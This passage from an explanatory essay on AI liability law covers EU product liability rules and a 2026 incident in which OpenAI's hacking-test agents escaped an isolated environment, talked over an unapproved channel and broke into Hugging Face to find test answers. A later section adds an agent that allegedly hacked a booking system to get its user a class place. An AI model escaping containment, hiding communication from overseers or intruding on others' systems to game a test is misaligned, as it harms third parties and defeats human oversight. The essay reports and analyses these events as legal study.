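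But legislators must choose the precautions in advance, and Dickinson's objection that they don't know enough to do so has some merit here. The EU conceded in 2026 that compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. As under negligence, a company that fulfils its duties pays nothing under the Act for any harm that still occurs.

A more specific objection is that companies further down the chain depend on information that only the model maker has. The software company can test whether its tool ranks women lower, but without access to the training data it may not find out why. If the model maker changes the model, earlier test results may no longer hold.

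The Act partly addresses this objection. Article 53 already requires the model maker to share information. From December 2027, Article 25 will also require a written agreement giving the software company the information and technical access it needs to comply. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to suppliers of AI models and made breaches punishable by fines.

A small customer will still struggle to enforce such an agreement, because it may not know what the model maker is withholding. Even the EU had to seek access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, The Next Web reported. A software company with 20 employees has far less leverage, so it will depend heavily on the Commission to check what model makers disclose.

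The model maker also lacks some of the relevant information. It cannot predict how its model will treat gaps in the CVs of people applying for night shifts, but the software company can test this cheaply. The software company should therefore have the duty to test the finished tool, provided the model maker discloses the weaknesses it already knows about.

The supermarket chain's duty of oversight may be less effective in practice than it appears. If the tool ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications, the recruiter never sees the good candidates whom the tool wrongly placed at the bottom. Watching the tool more closely would not help, but the chain could read a random sample of the low-ranked applications and compare the results for men and women. This would take a few hours and reveal errors that neither of the other two companies can see.

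## The EU Product Liability Directive: who compensates the injured person

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate anyone, so an injured person in the EU has to rely on other laws. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched on that day covered by neither directive, because the old one covers only products launched earlier. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

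Under the old directive, courts did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical device, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The new directive defines software as a product, and this includes AI systems wherever they run. In Europe, this settles whether an AI system is a product, which OpenAI and the Raine family are still disputing in California. The only software exempted is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a free model into a product it sells is still liable for the whole product.

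### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim, though an insurer that has paid for a victim's treatment can take over that part of the claim, and national law can let organisations sue on behalf of victims. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

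Victims can also recover lost wages and other financial losses resulting from such damage, as well as compensation for pain and suffering where national law allows it. They no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

The list leaves out purely financial loss, discrimination and damage to reputation, so it would not cover Jake Moffatt's air fare, the Munich publisher's lost sales or a job applicant's unfair rejection. It covers deaths like those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. It also covers the neighbour's poisoned fish in the earlier example, unless the pond is a commercial fish farm.

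### Who can be sued

Suppose a Dutch company sells a home insulin pump. An AI component from an Estonian developer predicts the patient's blood sugar, and the pump adjusts the dose. In 2029, two years after a patient bought the pump, the developer writes an update and the pump maker sends it to every customer. The updated component misreads a common type of glucose sensor. The pump delivers five times the right dose, and the patient collapses and suffers a serious head injury. The loss is €200,000, including €60,000 for hospital treatment, which a health insurer has paid.

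The patient can sue the pump maker, the AI developer or both. Other companies become liable mainly when the manufacturer is outside the EU or hard to find.

| Party | When it is liable for a defective product |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | In every case, including when the defect lies in a component it built in or approved |
| Component manufacturer | If the manufacturer built in or approved the component and it made the product defective |
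| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Warehousing and dispatch company | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Company that substantially modifies the product | If it acts outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies the product or puts it into service |
| Distributor | If nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
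| Online marketplace | As for a distributor, if consumers could think the marketplace itself was the seller |

A company also counts as the manufacturer if it sells somebody else's product under its own name or develops one for its own use. The table does not list ordinary deployers and users. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser does not put a product on the market, so other laws determine whether she must pay for mistakes in the letters.

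A deployer can become a manufacturer by retraining a system so heavily that its purpose or risks change. It then has a manufacturer's usual defences, and it also escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This extra defence works well for a car with new brakes and an old, faulty airbag, but poorly for a neural network, because further training can change the model's behaviour in ways nobody intended.

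### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to keep learning after it is sold. A drug pump that learns from a patient's habits and drifts towards dangerous doses can therefore be defective even if it was safe when new.

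The launch of a better product does not in itself make an older one defective. But if the manufacturer keeps control of a product after the sale, which includes being able to send updates, courts judge the product by what people expect at the moment that control ends. The pump maker therefore cannot ask a court to judge its pump only by what people expected in 2027.

It is less clear how often an AI system may be wrong before it counts as defective. Suppose the pump gives a dangerous dose once in 100,000 nights, and patients who calculate their own doses make such a mistake once in 10,000. An injured patient can argue that nobody expects a fivefold dose, and the company can argue that the pump is ten times safer than patients' own calculations. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers by the EU's Court of Justice that may help some patients. The court held that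 if a group of devices fails significantly more often than normal, each device can count as defective without proof that it was itself faulty. This reasoning suits AI because every copy of a model shares the same flaws, but it does not help someone injured by a rare error in an otherwise excellent model.

### How the patient proves the claim

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. The directive makes this easier in several steps:

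1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the pump's record of the dose. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. This could include the developer's test results. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
2. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Breaches of the AI Act's safety duties can count here once those duties apply.
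3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely.
5. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The patient in the example will probably succeed at the second and third steps, because a fivefold dose is an obvious malfunction and a collapse is a typical result of too much insulin. The fourth step would matter more if the pump had given 15% too much every night and the patient had fainted after several months. In Germany, where courts require near certainty, a patient who could show a 60% probability that a defect in the pump caused the fainting would normally lose without the fourth step, but could win with it unless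 the company disproved the claim.

Taylor Wessing objects that these rules favour claimants and are likely to hinder innovation. The objection has some force, because a company that cannot explain its own model may have to pay for harm the model didn't cause if it can't prove this. But somebody has to bear the cost of this uncertainty, and the patient can do very little to reduce it, while the company can keep good records and test the model.

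Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the fourth step available to more claimants. The directive generally bars member states from adopting stricter or milder rules than its own, so courts may have to decide whether the proposed wording is allowed.

### Defences, including unknowable risks

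A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The pump maker cannot use this defence, because it does not apply when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to supply an update necessary for safety. The AI developer has an additional defence if it can prove that the fault lay in the pump's design or the pump maker's instructions.

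The most important defence for AI frees a company from liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. The relevant period includes the time the company controls the product, so a company that still sends updates has to keep up with research.

AI developers do not satisfy this test merely because they cannot predict every output of their models. A trial with common glucose sensors would have revealed the pump's problem, so the defence fails there. The defence is more likely to succeed for a type of failure that no researcher has yet described. Suppose such a failure injures one patient in 2029, researchers publish the cause in 2030, and the company still hasn't fixed it when it injures another patient in 2031. The company may escape liability for the first injury but probably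 not for the second.

This defence comes close to the proposal by Li and colleagues to make developers strictly liable only for predictable risks. It reduces prevention only slightly, but the victim bears the loss. Member states may refuse to allow the defence under certain conditions. Finland will continue to refuse it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

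### Who pays first and who pays last

The pump maker and the AI developer are jointly and severally liable, so the patient and the health insurer can collect the whole €200,000 from either. They will probably choose the pump maker because it has more money and its name is on the product. Neither company can use its terms of sale to limit what it owes them.

A third party's mistake does not reduce the award. If a visiting nurse had silenced the pump's alarm, the pump maker would still owe the full €200,000, though it might recover part of that from the nurse's employer under national law. If the patient had carelessly silenced the alarm, a court could reduce or refuse the award.

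After paying, the pump maker can seek a contribution from the AI developer under national law. A court might assign 75% of the responsibility to the developer because it didn't test the update with common sensors, and 25% to the pump maker because it sent the update to every customer at once.

| Situation | Pump maker bears | AI developer bears | Patient and health insurer bear |
|---|---|---|---|
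| Both companies can pay | €50,000 | €150,000 | €0 |
| The developer has only €40,000 | €160,000 | €40,000 | €0 |
| The developer is small and the pump maker has waived its claim | €200,000 | €0 | €0 |
| The pump maker has no money but the developer can pay | €0 | €200,000 | €0 |
| The pump maker has no money and the developer has only €40,000 | €0 | €40,000 | €160,000 |

A manufacturer can agree by contract not to recover any compensation from a software company that supplied a component, but only if that company has fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or total assets of at most €10 million. These limits apply to the group as a whole, so subsidiaries of large groups do not qualify. The waiver does not bind the patient, who can still sue the developer directly.

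The waiver removes most of the developer's reason to test, but it does limited harm if the pump maker can check that the developer did the work. Suppose the test costs €20,000 and would eliminate a 20% chance of the accident. For a developer that expects to bear €150,000 of the loss, testing cuts the expected loss by €30,000, so it tests. With a waiver it saves almost nothing. A developer with only €40,000 would save just €8,000 even without a waiver, so it would not test in either case. Under a waiver the pump maker bears the whole €200,000, and the test cuts its expected loss by €40,000. It therefore has reason to pay for the test or make it a condition of the contract.

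When all the liable companies are insolvent, the directive allows member states to compensate victims through special schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue". It doesn't require member states to set up these schemes or manufacturers to carry insurance. In the last row of the table, the patient and the health insurer may therefore recover no more than €40,000.

### Time limits

Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They also lose the right to compensation ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, unless they have already sued.

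The ten-year limit on claims can expire before a faulty software update injures anyone. If the pump went on sale in January 2027 and a faulty update injured somebody in March 2037, the company would owe nothing under the directive, even if it still had full control of the product. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not.

### Late national laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had draft laws and seven had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

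These delays matter to victims because a directive does not bind private companies until national law implements it. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A victim who loses compensation because a government implemented the directive late may be able to sue the state. If the claim succeeds, taxpayers bear a loss that the manufacturer should have borne.

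### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Suppose the insulin pump had worked properly, but a home-care company had ignored the instructions and let an untrained employee set it up. The product would not be defective, so the patient would have to prove under national law that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. The company would have the records that could prove this.

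The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help with claims of this kind. It would have let courts order providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. But claimants would still have had to prove that the defendant was at fault.

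The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it on 6 October. Its stated reason was that governments were unlikely to agree on it. Supporters in the European Parliament blamed pressure from the technology industry (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). But Parliament's Internal Market Committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe, *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*).

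National law therefore still governs fault-based claims over AI (Baker McKenzie, 2026). This gap in EU law affects people with purely financial losses and people harmed by a deployer's or user's carelessness. It is narrower for job applicants, because EU equality law already shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer once there are signs of discrimination.

### Calls for a new proposal

The dispute resumed in 2026 after AI agents escaped from test environments. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission for a new proposal. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that AI companies should be held responsible for harm, just as a manufacturer is when its phone charger explodes (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

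Opponents answer that existing law is sufficient. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, considers the AI Act a full rulebook already. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission also pointed to the revised Product Liability Directive. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, replies that fines punish companies without compensating victims. He is right about the AI Act, and the Product Liability Directive does not entitle victims to compensation when a deployer's careless use of a sound product harms them.

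Another objection is that new rules would burden companies and drive AI development elsewhere. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal, argued that companies already face 27 national liability laws and that common rules would not create an administrative problem (Stieffatre, in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). His adviser Kai Zenner adds in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025) that trust in European AI would increase demand for it. Voss's argument is only partly convincing because the proposal would have left most differences between national fault rules in place. But a duty to disclose evidence would add little work for careful deployers, because the AI Act will already require those with high-risk systems to keep logs.

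The Internal Market Committee's complaint that the proposal was "premature" is stronger, because nobody yet knows how courts will apply the Product Liability Directive's presumptions. But the Commission's first evaluation is not due until December 2030, and a narrow disclosure rule would not have to wait for it. A study for Parliament goes much further and proposes strict liability for providers, deployers or both, depending on how involved each was, when high-risk AI causes harm (Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*). This would compensate more victims, but a deployer could have to pay even if it had followed every instruction.

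Van Sparrentak also wants a new liability law to cover AI that companies are still testing. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Even if that defence failed, a business could not claim for a break-in to its servers by an escaped AI agent, because the directive compensates only individuals.

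## The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 and proposals for strict developer liability

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using fewer safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they got out of the isolated test environment, exchanged messages over an unapproved channel, and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. Most of them already had the answer they needed, so the attack did not improve their scores.

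Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July OpenAI discovered that the intruders were its own agents, and said so publicly a day later.

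OpenAI could almost certainly have prevented the break-in at the lowest cost. It already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight. People also saw warning signs. In late May, one team saw an agent using the unapproved channel and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how far the problem went, and the tests resumed within days.

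Letting the agents give up would have been another easy precaution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their channel were among those 198.

The agents also exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's security, some of them previously unknown. Hugging Face could have looked harder for them, but it would have had to defend against every possible attacker, while OpenAI only had to watch its own test.

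### Who paid for the break-in

Hugging Face bore the first losses, because it had to contain the attack and work out what had happened. Its investigators reviewed more than 17,000 actions by the agents. Commercial AI tools blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so Hugging Face used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026).

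Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power, so that outside developers could build defences against such attacks. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* calls this an invoice, but the sum is not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, and it would benefit a much wider group. Delangue did not sue, and OpenAI had not agreed to his requests by late July. OpenAI published a technical report in late August, but a week later, in a letter of 2 September, the congressman Greg Casar complained that it had still not released the logs (Rep. Casar's office (2026)).

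OpenAI had costs of its own. It spent 3 million hours of chip time on its investigation, though it may have taken the chips from its existing research budget. Experts consulted by Forlini (2026) in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* valued that time at between $4 million and $15 million. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, and that its new safeguards add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training. These costs give OpenAI a reason to be careful regardless of the law. But they depend on publicity and on OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, and have little to do with how much harm other people suffered.

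Informal deals suit companies that expect to keep working together. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and Delangue praised its help with the investigation (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). A small business with no public profile could not expect anyone to take a $100 million request seriously. The agents had also broken into other services. OpenAI later disclosed attacks on Australian government websites, and taxpayers bear any losses from those attacks that OpenAI does not repay.

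### The LASST lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawsuit's main allegations are that about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel, that about 700 took part in the attack, and that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act.

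Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can claim damages under that Act, including the cost of checking what an intruder did. Hugging Face could therefore claim the cost of its investigation, but LASST cannot claim damages. LASST relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice that has caused it to lose money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued an insurer over the insurer's treatment of doctors. But a judge may doubt that a break-in at an unrelated company forced LASST to spend anything.

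The Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages, so LASST is seeking only an injunction. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without permission, as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes this would make OpenAI and its competitors change how they develop models. The injunction would mostly repeat a law that already binds OpenAI, but would add the threat of contempt of court. Because it would cover only knowing access, OpenAI could still argue that it did not know what its agents were doing.

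Knowledge is probably also the hardest thing for LASST to prove. The computer-crime law covers people who act knowingly. LASST alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's staff or officers either knew about the access or deliberately ignored it. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written this, a court might well have treated the employer as knowing it too, but no established rule treats a company as knowing what its software writes. The evidence about OpenAI's staff is mixed. Some saw agents reach the internet in May, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened.

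LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 as AB 316, a bill supported by Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, whose office published *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Under the law, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In California, Air Canada could not have used the argument the tribunal attributed to it, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

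California Civil Code section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents are to blame and the company is not. The law firm Baker Botts calls this ban "narrow but targeted". The section does not itself make anyone liable, and it leaves every other defence open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agents would do, or that Hugging Face's security was partly to blame. The foreseeability argument is weak here, given what staff saw in May, and it will be weaker in the next case because OpenAI has publicly called this incident a "warning shot". A more technical problem is that the section covers harm to the plaintiff, while LASST's own loss is indirect.

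OpenAI calls the incident serious but says the lawsuit, which is still pending, is "completely without merit". Fifteen states have also demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

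### An agent that acts for a user

OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so there was no separate deployer or user to blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which the roles are easier to separate. A man told his AI agent to find him a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer.

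The user set the goal, but asking for a place in a full class is not careless, since people often cancel. The developer could probably have prevented the harm more easily by training the agent to stop when a system refuses access, which would also protect other booking systems. If the user had told the agent to get him a place by any means necessary, he would be more to blame, because he could have prevented the harm by leaving out those words. A rule like section 1714.46 would stop both the user and the developer from blaming the agent, but it would not divide the loss between them.

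Like Moffatt's air fare, the loss is too small for liability to deter much unless someone can combine many such claims, as class actions and state attorneys general sometimes do.

### Five proposals

Several American politicians and campaigners want to change who pays when an AI agent harms a third party. Senator Josh Hawley, who also co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, has introduced a bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

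Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a third bill, which would give developers a duty of care. They had published no text by mid-September, but *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises accounts from people close to the talks. The other two proposals are model bills for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. One is in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), and the other is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*.

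| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking by agents | Recklessness, with criminal as well as civil liability |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that their agents cause to third parties | Clearer rules that make it easier to sue |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks | A duty to design products with the aim of preventing such risks; the government could also block releases |
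| Model bill on catastrophic harm | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Strict liability, with no need to prove a defect |
| Model bill on product liability | Developers as manufacturers, and distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm | Harm from a defective advanced model | Product liability, joint and several |

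The bill on catastrophic harm is the strictest, but it would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in because the damage was far too small. It also sets a sharp threshold. If a model's failure kills 99 people and destroys $900 million worth of property, the victims must prove negligence or a defect, but they would not have to if one more person died. The bill softens this by adding up the harm over any 12-month period, so many medium-sized accidents can together reach the threshold.

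The product liability bill has no such threshold. It would require courts to consider how the developer tested, secured and monitored the model, and whether a person could realistically have stopped it. But the bill builds on existing product liability law, which normally covers products that a company supplies to others. The model mainly responsible for the break-in never left OpenAI, so a court might decide that it was not a product under that law. European law has a similar gap for models that companies are still testing.

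Hawley and Murphy's bill fits the break-in best. A developer is reckless if it knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. A jury could find a company reckless for running hacking tests without its usual safeguards after its staff had seen agents reach the internet. But the bill would not cover developers that were merely careless. Any federal proposal that doesn't pass before January 2027 will need a sponsor in the next Congress. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, possibly including section 1714.46, depending on its wording.

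### The view that existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that these would be more effective than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Trump wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of control. On 9 October his AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", but it did not say what would happen to those that refused.

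At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that judges have often adapted old rules to new machines. He thinks state tort law and the federal ban on unfair trade practices could already apply to AI companies, which is close to Dickinson's argument. But Ohm does not consider existing law sufficient, and he urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

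The break-in exposes several gaps in the law. Hacking laws usually require knowledge or intent, standards that Ohm notes were written for human offenders. British law may have the same weakness. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a company that negligently or recklessly releases an AI system that commits such a break-in. American negligence law seldom compensates strangers for purely financial losses, and most of the cost of a break-in is staff time spent on investigation and repair. A developer could therefore carelessly let its agents escape and have a good chance of paying nothing.

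Courts could close part of this gap without legislation by treating the development of advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Under the usual American test, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to treat AI this way if they regard it as socially useful. OpenAI's account of the break-in makes it less likely still, because if ordinary monitoring would have stopped the agents, a judge can say that reasonable care works and that the claimant should prove negligence.

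### Why supporters want strict liability

In a negligence case, a court must judge what a careful company would have done, which is difficult in a field this new. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, the court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have monitored these tests in July 2026. Delangue told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents "sounds like 101". But when Anthropic checked its own records after the break-in, it found three unrelated incidents in which its AI had done the same thing, so weak controls on tests were not unique to OpenAI.

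If judges measure care by what the rest of the industry does, a whole industry can be careless without being found negligent. Judges can demand more, as Learned Hand did in 1932 when he found the owners of two tugboats at fault because the boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried them. But a radio was cheap and its benefits were obvious, whereas the value of extra work on an AI monitor is hard to judge. Strict liability leaves that judgment to the developer instead of the court.

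The other main argument for strict liability is that developers can otherwise ignore risks to strangers. Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's test and could not charge for the risk, so OpenAI could ignore that risk when it decided how to run the test. Negligence law corrects this only for precautions that a court can identify. OpenAI found that agents that used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning did most of the damage, but a court would be very unlikely to rule that a company had let its models think for too long, or that it should not have trained one of them. Strict liability makes the developer account for the risk in those decisions too, as in Shavell's example of careful drivers.

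Even under strict liability, a victim must still prove that a particular model caused the harm, which was easy here only because OpenAI admitted it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts can often infer fault from the circumstances, as when an automated car runs a red light. An anonymous attack on a server gives courts far less evidence for such an inference.

### Punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure

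Even under strict liability, developers would not bear most of the cost of the largest risks, because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer or insurer can pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for those risks in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, the court would add punitive damages based on the uninsurable risk the developer took. Unlike ordinary punitive damages, these would not require malice or recklessness.

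Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but if the developer and its insurers can pay only $10 billion, they expect to pay just $1 million a year. Everybody else bears the other $99 million. Suppose the same lack of control also causes a smaller break-in every other year on average, each doing $5 million of damage. To make the developer bear the remaining $99 million a year, a court would have to add $198 million to the award for each small break-in.

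Suppose the developer could halve both risks by spending $30 million a year on better controls. Under strict liability alone, it expects to pay $2.5 million a year for small break-ins and $1 million for the catastrophe, so the controls would save it only $1.75 million. With Weil's punitive damages, it expects to pay $102.5 million in total, so the controls would save it about $51 million and it would buy them.

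This works only if small and large accidents have a common cause. A developer that blocks minor break-ins with a filter, but does nothing about agents that ignore their limits, would avoid the punitive damages and leave the catastrophe just as likely. Weil would therefore award more punitive damages when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify, because better control of the agents would also reduce the risk of a similar attack on a hospital or a bank.

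Estimating the risk is a bigger problem. Supporters of strict liability say that courts cannot judge whether a monitor was worth its price, yet Weil's proposal requires courts to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If a jury in the example chose 1 in 100,000, the punitive damages would fall to about a tenth of the original amount. Weil's supporters can fairly answer that the current estimate is in effect zero, which is probably a worse guess.

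American law would have to change too. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages will seldom be constitutional if they are ten or more times the compensation, and in the example they are almost 40 times as large. Tesla is already arguing for a one-to-one limit in *Benavides*. Punitive damages also require a lawsuit, and the main victim of the Hugging Face break-in didn't sue. But if $198 million in punitive damages were available, more victims would sue, and those that preferred a private deal could negotiate from a much stronger position than Delangue did.

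### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, objects that liability after the fact can also discourage developers from investigating risks. A company that studies its models' dangers creates documents that victims can later use against it, and it can avoid creating them by not doing the research.

Whether this happens depends heavily on the liability rule. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an unfixed flaw has a 50% chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million. An investigation costs $2 million and always finds any flaw, and a repair costs $5 million. Investigating, and repairing when necessary, costs $3 million on average, so it is clearly worthwhile.

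| Rule | Expected damages without an investigation | Expected cost with one | Does the developer investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and victims can always prove the cause | $10m | $3m | Yes |
| Strict liability, but victims can prove the cause only one time in four | $2.5m | $3m | No |
| Negligence, and courts find one time in five that the developer should have known | $2m | $3m | No |
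| Recklessness, and courts never blame a developer that did not know | $0 | $3m | No |

Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore strongest against rules that depend on what the developer knew, including Hawley and Murphy's recklessness standard. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only with evidence that the ignorance was deliberate. Strict liability encourages developers to investigate as long as victims can prove what caused the harm without the developer's help. Otherwise, it also gives developers a reason not to investigate.

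OpenAI's conduct offers some support for both sides. It investigated at considerable expense and published embarrassing findings, which LASST then quoted in its complaint. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have", which is much more useful to a plaintiff. A company that had read the complaint first might have investigated or published less. But lawsuits were already an obvious possibility when OpenAI did all this, and it went ahead because customers, investors and 15 states wanted an explanation. Developers have less reason to investigate a flaw that nobody has noticed yet, and Ramakrishnan's argument is mainly about such flaws.

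Legislators could reduce this problem by penalizing developers for not knowing about their models' defects. The product liability bill would require developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and would let a court assume that any missing records would have counted against the developer. In the example, this would raise the developer's one-in-five chance of losing. It would help less when a victim can't prove what caused the harm, because the assumption concerns only whether the model was defective.

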